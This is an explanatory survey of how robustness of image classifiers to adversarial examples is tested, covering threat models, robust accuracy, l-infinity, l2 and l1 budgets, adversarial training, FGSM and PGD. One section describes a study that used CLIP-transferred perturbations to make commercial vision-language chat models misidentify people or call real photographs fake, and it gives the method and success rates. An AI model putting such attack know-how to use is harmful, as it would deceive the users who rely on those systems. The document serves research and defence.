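# Testing defences against adversarial examples: l-infinity, l2 and unrestricted perturbations

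## What a claim of robustness says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although people would still classify it correctly. In a photograph, the alteration can be too faint to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found that later work quickly showed that the tests behind most of them were wrong or incomplete. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that despite some progress over ten years of research, neural networks are still far easier to fool than the human eye. A defence with impressive results in its own paper may therefore offer no protection, and checking it requires an exact statement of what it should withstand.

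### The classifier and its mistakes

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each image $x$ is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier $f$ maps this point to one score per class, called a logit. The model's answer is the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A loss function $L$ measures how far the output is from the true class $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$, which is near zero when the model is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong.

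Training changes a model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead change the image to raise the loss, using a gradient computed in the same way. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent on the input to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of classifier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and found such an example close to every image they tried, on every network they studied.

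### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence because, without it, either no experiment could contradict the claim of robustness or any experiment could. For example, an attacker allowed to replace the image with a different one would always succeed.

An attack is either untargeted, where any wrong class counts as a success, or targeted, where the model must output a class the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not every untargeted success hits the chosen class. In some applications only one kind of error matters. The maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as benign, and very little about benign programs flagged as malicious.

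An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's weights and gradients, to several grades of black-box access. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separates three of these grades. The attacker may build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer to the real one, query the real model for its probabilities, or see only the predicted class. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, which use less information. A defence that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones, so most of the literature tests in the white-box setting.

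Researchers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because a defence can easily look robust when its design is hidden. This follows a rule from cryptography that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that security should rest only on a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers at each classification meet both conditions, provided that the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because anyone who can work out the expected output can find the vector by subtraction.

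There is also evidence that hiding a model does little to hinder an attacker. In one experiment, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker only 100 sample files and the labels that a PDF classifier returned for them, without access to the trained classifier or its training data. Using a substitute model built from these, the attacker evaded the real classifier almost as often as with full knowledge of it. A company that keeps its weights private may still reasonably claim robustness if it specifies that the claim covers only black-box attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that even a black-box claim should assume the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. They add that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a model more robust.

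The remaining element is capability, the set $\Delta$ of changes open to the attacker. For images, $\Delta$ usually contains all perturbations below a fixed size, the budget, in some norm. A common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard of defences, uses budgets small enough that the true class should stay the same throughout $\Delta$. If it does, every misclassification inside $\Delta$ is an error, and a computer can count errors without a person checking each altered image. Unrestricted examples have no such budget, so a computer can no longer count errors this way. Outside image recognition, the natural limits can be of another kind. For example, Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add keywords to a PDF file but never remove any, because removal tends to corrupt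 the file.

A claim of robustness applies only within its own threat model. If the claim covers perturbations up to a given size in one norm, an adversarial example whose perturbation is larger, or is small only in another norm, does not refute it, though the example may show that the defence is of little practical use.

### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which no point of the allowed set leads to a wrong answer. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$,

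$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c} f(x_i+\delta)_c=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Since "no change" is itself a member of $\Delta$, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The formula also rules out a cheap kind of stability. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never changes its answer under attack, but on the ten equally large classes of CIFAR-10 it scores 10% on both measures.

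Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Defended models close part of that gap but lose some clean accuracy. Across the 98 defended models that RobustBench lists for the same dataset and budget, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. A model with exactly those scores would classify about 8,750 of 10,000 test images correctly without an attack, and an attacker could turn some 3,400 of these into errors. Bunzel also found that ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture had clean accuracy 7.59 points higher on average.

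The claim is hard to check because of the words "for every". If an 8-bit image may change by 8 levels in either direction, each of its 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidate images around a single photograph, far too many to try. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody expects an efficient exact algorithm that works for every network.

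Random sampling is no substitute for searching for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

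Researchers therefore search with an attack, a procedure $A$ that picks one perturbation $\delta_A(x_i)$ from $\Delta$ for each image, and they report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. How this measured share relates to the true one follows in two steps. If an image is truly robust, every perturbation in $\Delta$ leaves the answer right, including the one that $A$ picked, so the image also counts as correct in the measurement. Some images may count as correct only because $A$ picked badly. Hence

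$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack } A,$$

for any attack whatever that keeps to the allowed set. The measured value is an upper bound, and a better attack can only bring it closer to the truth.

A successful attack on an image proves that a permitted change makes the model err, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists, because the search may have missed it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) write $L(\theta)$ for a model's true average worst-case loss and $\hat L(\theta,A)$ for the loss that a particular attack achieves. They call $L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,A)$ the model's obscurity to that attack. A paper can report only $\hat L$, and a good score alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has few adversarial examples or has many that the attack misses.

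The second case is common. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that removes suspected perturbations from ImageNet photographs before classification. Its original evaluation had reported 75% accuracy, but a stronger search within the same budget reduced this to 0%. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence on CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10%. Neither model had changed between the two measurements. Biggio and colleagues had met the same problem in their 2013 experiments. Their neural networks seemed much more robust than their other classifiers, but this was because the decision function had flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gradient descent stalls. When the researchers added a term that steered the search towards typical harmless files, the search succeeded in evading the networks.

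Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for the defender, because it is a claim that no attack exists. They advise researchers who believe they have a working defence to try as hard as they can to break it. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image, and the lower bound is the share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate.

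### Training against the worst case

The same definition suggests how to build a defence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already trained a network on adversarial examples that they produced with a fast method, a single step along the sign of the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave this practice, called adversarial training, the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of the worst loss within the allowed set small:

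$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of images and their true classes, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over it. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of changing the image within $\Delta$ while the weights stay fixed, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing the weights. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, a program searches for perturbations that raise the loss, normally by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small gradient steps and returns the image to the allowed set after each one. The program then updates the weights as usual, but on the altered images instead of the originals.

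A small enough value of the inner maximum would guarantee robustness around an image. With cross-entropy, a wrong answer means that the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If the worst loss around an image is lower than that, no permitted change can fool the model there. Adversarial training in practice does not provide this guarantee, because PGD finds a high loss but not provably the highest, so the upper-bound problem affects training too. Uesato and colleagues warn that a model may learn to defeat the particular search used in training while its true worst-case loss stays high. A trainer therefore needs a strong attack for the same reason that an evaluator does.

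### An attack on models in service

For years, critics could question why anyone would make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives one motive. Many people now use vision-language models, chat systems that answer questions about pictures, to check what a picture shows. An attacker who controls what such a model perceives can make it state a falsehood while it accurately reports what it perceives and follows its safety rules.

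Their threat model is black-box. The attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture of the target and may in most cases change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The researchers ran PGD on several public CLIP models, which map pictures and captions into a common vector space, until the altered picture's vector lay close to that of a picture or phrase they had chosen. They then gave the altered picture to commercial systems. In one experiment they perturbed photographs of ten public figures, each towards each of the other nine, which made 90 images. Grok 4.2 named the attacker's chosen person in 54.4% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.2%, with Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick in between. The untargeted rates were far higher, with the four models failing to name the person actually shown in 84% to 96% of cases. The researchers left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of this test because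 both models decline to identify people, but both sometimes called photographs of well-known historical events fake after the images had been moved towards the words "fake news".

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used no new technique, so their figures are a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. Gemini's 22.2% is therefore weak evidence that it resists such attacks better than Grok, because perturbations made on CLIP may simply transfer to it less well. However, attacks on pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed a budget of 32/255 instead of the usual 8/255, and even at 8/255 an attentive viewer may notice traces of the perturbation in a high-resolution image.

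## The l-infinity and l2 budgets

A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each value, and a norm reduces that list to a single number for its size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $d$ entries,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2}.$$

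The allowed set, called a ball, contains every $\delta$ whose norm is at most the budget $\varepsilon$, as long as the altered values stay between 0 and 1. Croce and colleagues use budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) test at the same three budgets in *Adversarial Frontiers* and add an l2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet.

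### What each budget permits

With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every value in the image at once, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. This produces a faint texture over the whole picture. An l2 budget limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can distribute unevenly. With an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which is about 127 levels, and leave the rest alone. The same budget also allows changing 254 values by 8 levels each, or all 3,072 values by 2.3 levels each.

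Neither set contains the other. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the perturbation sits at a corner of the l-infinity ball, and its l2 length is $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$, more than three times the l2 budget. A change of 127 levels to one value fits the l2 budget but is about sixteen times too large for the l-infinity budget. The two norms are linked by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty,$$

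so a guarantee in one norm always gives some guarantee in the other, but a much smaller one. The largest l-infinity ball that fits inside the l2 ball of 0.5 has radius $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255. The largest l2 ball inside the l-infinity ball of 8/255 has radius 0.031.

The factor $\sqrt d$ also makes l2 budgets hard to compare across image sizes. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values. A corner of the l-infinity ball of radius 4/255 around it is at an l2 distance of 6.1, although each value changes by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

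### How robustness in one norm carries over to another

Papers that cover several norms usually include the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. The common l1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, which is enough to turn four black pixels white or to change every value in the image by one level.

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, PreActResNet-18, against one norm at a time and against l-infinity and l1 together, then tested each version under l-infinity, l2 and l1. The table gives their results with the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. "Union" is the share of images on which the model withstands the attacks in all three norms.

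| Trained against | Clean (%) | l-infinity, 8/255 (%) | l2, 0.5 (%) | l1, 12 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 78.60 | 45.81 | 58.20 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| l2 | 87.58 | 25.91 | 65.53 | 25.00 | 20.52 |
| l1 | 84.08 | 17.10 | 59.15 | 53.05 | 17.10 |
| l-infinity and l1 | 79.21 | 40.84 | 64.86 | 52.15 | 40.37 |

Training against l-infinity attacks also protects well against l2 attacks at these budgets, but hardly at all against l1 attacks. Training against l2 attacks gives only a little over half the l-infinity accuracy of training against l-infinity attacks directly. The l-infinity model scores higher under l2 attack (58.20%) than under l-infinity attack (45.81%) because an l2 budget of 0.5 is less dangerous to it than an l-infinity budget of 8/255. A larger l2 budget would reverse the order, so the scores don't show that the model resists l2 attacks better in general.

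The pattern follows from what each attacker does with the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Near the image the margin is roughly linear, so the l-infinity attacker does best by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. The l2 attacker moves along the gradient itself, and the l1 attacker spends everything on the most sensitive value. They lower the margin by about

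$$\varepsilon_\infty\sum_i|g_i|,\qquad \varepsilon_2\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2},\qquad \varepsilon_1\max_i|g_i|$$

respectively. If a model is equally sensitive to all 3,072 values, the l-infinity attacker at 8/255 does about 3.5 times as much damage as the l2 attacker at 0.5. If the sensitivity is all in one value, the l2 attacker does 16 times as much. A model can therefore lower its l-infinity risk by depending on a few values, and this leaves it open to an l1 attacker who rewrites exactly those.

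Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found a similar pattern with the same kind of network. Their l-infinity model kept 50.7% accuracy under l-infinity attacks (at 0.03, slightly below 8/255), 57.3% under l2 and 16.0% under l1. Their l2 model kept 46.6% under l1 attacks, whereas Yan and colleagues measured 25.00% at the same budget. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but the older l1 attacks may also have been too weak.

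### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in some settings no model can withstand attacks under two different norms. In their example, the class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and one feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ most of the time. The other $d$ features are each random with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so each is nearly useless alone but their sum is informative. A classifier can resist small l-infinity changes by relying on $x_0$, but an l1 attacker can then flip that single feature. Relying on the sum instead protects against l1 changes, but an l-infinity attacker can move every feature by $2\eta$ and make them look like features of the other class. The theorem states that with an l-infinity budget of $2\eta$ and an l1 budget of 2, every classifier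 has an average error of at least 1/2 over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof extends to other pairs of norms but not to l-infinity with l2. Tramèr and Boneh also warn that the distributions it uses are much simpler than real data. People can recognise a photograph after a small change of either kind, so some classifier can evidently be robust to both.

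For real images they tried two extensions of adversarial training, both of which build one adversarial example per norm for each training image. The "max" strategy trains only on the example with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), a model trained only against l-infinity had 71.0% accuracy in that norm and 16.4% on the union of the two. The max strategy raised accuracy on the union to 61.1%. The best l1 model had 66.2% accuracy in l1, so a model that matched both single-norm models could have scored at most 66.2% on the union, about five points above the max strategy. The same approach did much worse on the handwritten digits of MNIST, partly because training produced gradient masking against l1 and l2 attacks instead of robustness to them.

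Maini and colleagues attribute this to attacks that each search only one ball. Their method, multi steepest descent, tries one step in each norm at every iteration, returns each result to its own ball and keeps the one with the highest loss. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it reached 47.0% accuracy on the union of l-infinity 0.03, l2 0.5 and l1 12, compared with 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. Its union accuracy was three times that of their model trained only on l-infinity, but its l-infinity accuracy was 2.7 points lower and its clean accuracy 2.2 points lower.

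If training uses one adversarial example per norm, computing time grows in proportion to the number of norms. Yan and colleagues instead draw one norm at random for each batch. Training a large network this way took them 51 hours 59 minutes for l-infinity and l1 together, compared with 51 hours 47 minutes for l-infinity alone.

Their joint model also scored 64.86% under l2, nearly as much as the model trained on l2, although its training included no l2 attacks. The linear approximation explains this. Since $\sum_i g_i^2\le \max_i|g_i|\cdot\sum_i|g_i|$, an l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can do at most $0.5\sqrt{M}$ damage, where $M$ is the product on the right. The larger of the l-infinity and l1 damages is at least their geometric mean, $\sqrt{(8/255)\times 12}\,\sqrt{M}\approx 0.61\sqrt{M}$. To the extent that the model is linear near the image, and ignoring the limits of the pixel range,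 the l2 attacker therefore can't do more damage than the stronger of the other two, so a model that withstands both also withstands l2.

An attacker gains little by combining norms. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between an l-infinity change and an l1 change on the same image, their max model's accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Progress on harder datasets is modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) distributes images among several expert networks. It reports 18.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On ImageNet-100, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%.

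### Reading multi-norm results

Union accuracies from different papers are often not comparable, because the budgets and the meaning of "union" vary. *S2O* (2026) reports them for two sets of budgets, one with 2/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, the other with 8/255 and 1.5. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies. For the l-infinity model in the table above, that average would be 52.0%, but the true union accuracy over those two norms can't exceed 45.81%, because an image that fails in one norm fails in the union. Yan and colleagues list a union accuracy of 27.71% and an l-infinity accuracy of 26.15% for one vision transformer, so by the same reasoning at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

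Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench l-infinity leaderboard under several norms and reports that accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below l-infinity accuracy. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives 11.2 points for that gap. The tests used only one l1 attack and two l2 attacks, and the paper lists several budgets for each norm without stating which produced the 23.5-point figure. The direction agrees with the other studies, in which l-infinity models were also least robust to l1 perturbations. The size of the drop is not reliable, and a weak l1 attack would understate it. The l-infinity model in the table above lost almost 38 points between the two norms.

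### The dispute over norm budgets

Norm budgets became standard largely because they are exact and easy to check. A program can decide whether a change is allowed with a single pass over the pixel values. Two laboratories that use the same norm and the same $\varepsilon$ test the same claim. PGD also needs to return perturbations to the allowed set, which is easy under both norms. For l-infinity the program clips each value, and for l2 it shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$. Proofs of robustness also need a precisely defined allowed set.

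Choosing a particular $\varepsilon$ is harder to defend. Dong and colleagues found that one defence could beat another at one budget and lose to it at another. Scionis and colleagues measured the accuracy of 30 robust models over the whole range of budgets. When they moved away from the usual budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet models changed by at least two under l-infinity. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. This avoids choosing an arbitrary budget, but the area extends to the budget at which every model has failed on every image, where people may no longer see the original class.

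Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that real attackers seldom have to keep a change imperceptible. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it, add a border or choose another picture, and has no reason to limit how much the pixel values change. The objection is strongest where no person compares the altered image with the original. It is weaker where the attacker has to deceive a model without alerting a person looking at the same picture, as in the attacks on commercial chat systems that answer questions about images. Even there, a norm only roughly measures whether the viewer will notice anything.

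Another objection is that a change inside the ball can alter the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits, within budgets that the models withstood, until people read a different digit. The models' predictions did not change, in some cases provably. These inputs are called invariance-based adversarial examples because the prediction stays the same when it should change. They fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. Robust accuracy compares every prediction inside the ball with the class of the original image, so when a 3 has been turned into an 8, it counts "3" as correct and "8" as an error.

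A large enough budget makes this conflict unavoidable. If two images of different classes lie less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the point halfway between them belongs to both balls, and a classifier that is robust around both images would have to assign it both classes. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues used an l2 budget of 2, which is enough to turn four black pixels white in a 28-by-28 drawing and might open or close a gap in a thin stroke. On CIFAR-10, an l2 budget of 0.5 can't turn even one black pixel white. The objection is therefore much stronger against large budgets on simple drawings than against the usual budgets on photographs.

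The common reply to both objections is that norm robustness is a minimum requirement. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary whatever a realistic attacker would do, provided that no change within the budget alters the true class. A larger $\varepsilon$ is therefore not always a better target, since beyond some point the budget includes changes that do alter the true class, and a model should not be required to ignore them.

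There is some evidence that meeting the requirement also helps under other threat models. Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were more robust even under threat models they had not been trained for. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks, starting from an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model. It reports that training against norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, while training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones. The benefit can be small, however. Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity model had 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity noise, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between l-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts.

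The reply also justifies more than the usual tests. Recolouring four pixels leaves a photograph as recognisable as adding a faint texture does, so the argument that l-infinity robustness is necessary applies equally to l1 robustness. The main leaderboard has no l1 ranking, and the l-infinity model that Yan and colleagues trained withstood l1 perturbations on only about one image in twelve.

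## How an attack searches inside the budget

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the most damaging perturbation. A neural network is roughly linear only over short distances, so most attacks on networks repeat this calculation at a series of points.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

Suppose an input has three values and a classifier's margin (the true class's lead in logits) is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The weights are $w=(3,-1,2)$ and the margin at the input is 0.3. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $3\delta_1-\delta_2+2\delta_3$, and the perturbed input reaches the boundary between two classes when the margin falls to zero.

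An l-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ lets each value move by up to $\varepsilon$. The direction depends only on the sign of each weight, so the attacker lowers the first and third values, whose weights are positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The margin then falls by $3\varepsilon+\varepsilon+2\varepsilon=6\varepsilon$, so the smallest sufficient change is $0.3/6=0.05$ per value.

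With an l2 budget, it pays to change the values with larger weights more. The margin falls fastest in the direction $-w$, where a change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{9+1+4}\approx 3.74\,\varepsilon$. The smallest sufficient change therefore has length $0.3/3.74\approx 0.08$, and it is about $(-0.064,\ 0.021,\ -0.043)$. For any linear classifier with margin $m$, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the two solutions as

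$$\delta_\infty=-\frac{m}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad \delta_2=-\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^{2}}\,w,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

The example also shows why random noise is a poor attack. Only one of the eight ways to move three values up or down by 0.05 reaches the boundary. With 3,072 equal weights, moving every value in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 3,072 units, while random moves mostly cancel and typically change it by only about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ units.

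### One step along the gradient

In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The l2 version divides the gradient by its length and moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along it:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\qquad x'=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}.$$

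For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the strongest perturbation within the budget, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error of one such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

FGSM is less reliable on neural networks, because the direction given by the gradient at the original image may stop being harmful a short distance away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in networks made of many linear pieces, an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. The networks were also less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) let FGSM use any budget it needed to make an ImageNet classifier output a randomly chosen class. It succeeded on 2% of images, while a version with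 many small steps succeeded on 99%.

### Projected gradient descent

Unlike FGSM, PGD computes a new gradient before each of its steps. For an image $x$, a budget $\varepsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random perturbation $\delta$ inside the ball, and clip $x+\delta$ to pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x+\delta$.
3. Add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ to $\delta$ for l-infinity, or $\alpha\,g/\|g\|_2$ for l2.
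4. Project $\delta$ back into the ball. For l-infinity, clip each entry to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For l2, multiply $\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ if it is longer than $\varepsilon$.
5. Clip $x+\delta$ to values between 0 and 1 again. This can't push $\delta$ out of the ball, because it only moves values closer to the original.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then restart from another random point. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

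Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models with several settings. The table gives the remaining accuracy, with one run per image unless noted.

| Attack | MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 (%) | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 | – |
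| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 | – |
| PGD on the logit difference | 94.0 (40 steps) | 46.8 (30 steps) |

The step size has to be large enough for the search to reach every part of the ball. A common rule, which *The Shape of Events* (2026) follows, is $\alpha=2.5\,\varepsilon/K$ for $K$ steps. The steps then add up to $2.5\,\varepsilon$, so a value that starts at one edge of its allowed range can cross to the other edge, $2\varepsilon$ away.

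Steps that are too small can make PGD weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this on tabular cybersecurity data with a step size of 0.01, and PGD was stronger than FGSM only at 0.05 and above. The paper describes the effect as specific to normalised tabular data, but it can also happen with images. If the steps add up to exactly $\varepsilon$ and the search starts at the original image, a pixel value reaches the edge of its allowed range only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Steps that are too large make the search jump between distant points without settling on a good one. Auto-PGD, a variant that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them when progress stalls.

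Taking more steps strengthens the attack until the loss levels off. In the table, going from 7 to 20 steps lowers the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 4.2 points. *MemLoss* (2025) reports only slight further drops in accuracy for another CIFAR-10 model with more steps or restarts, and concludes that the attack is close to its full effect. This is reasonable evidence that extending the same search won't help, but a different search might, especially if the model's gradients are misleading.

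Restarts help when a single run gets stuck at a poor point. On MNIST, 20 restarts of 40 steps lowered accuracy further than a single run of 100 steps, but needed 800 gradient computations per image instead of 100. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see how much the starting point matters. The runs ended far apart in the ball but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD, although they could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

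The conjecture has held up well for their own models. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) lists the lowest accuracies known by then as 88.0% for the MNIST model and 44.0% for the CIFAR-10 model, both less than two points below the lowest PGD results in the table.

Restarts seem to matter less for ranking models than for measuring each model's robustness. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ran l2 PGD with two step sizes on 20 models, and the rankings with one restart and with five correlated above 0.97. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate but did not change the models' ranking. Both papers compared similar models, and their results would not necessarily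 hold if one of the models had gradients that mislead the attack.

The remaining choice is the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the right class. PGD ignores the length of the gradient, but a computer may round a very small gradient to exactly zero, which leaves no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner found this in networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that had made the logits of one network about 80 times larger. The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, but it isn't always the better loss. In the table, PGD on the logit difference is slightly weaker than ordinary PGD on both datasets, even though it took more steps on CIFAR-10.

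### PGD step by step

A PGD test normally reports only whether the attack succeeded. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded what happens at every step. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and a network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one version on ordinary images and two with PGD, at l-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. A 20-step attack with three restarts on all 10,000 test images gave these accuracies:

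| Training | Clean (%) | Budget 0.1 (%) | Budget 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

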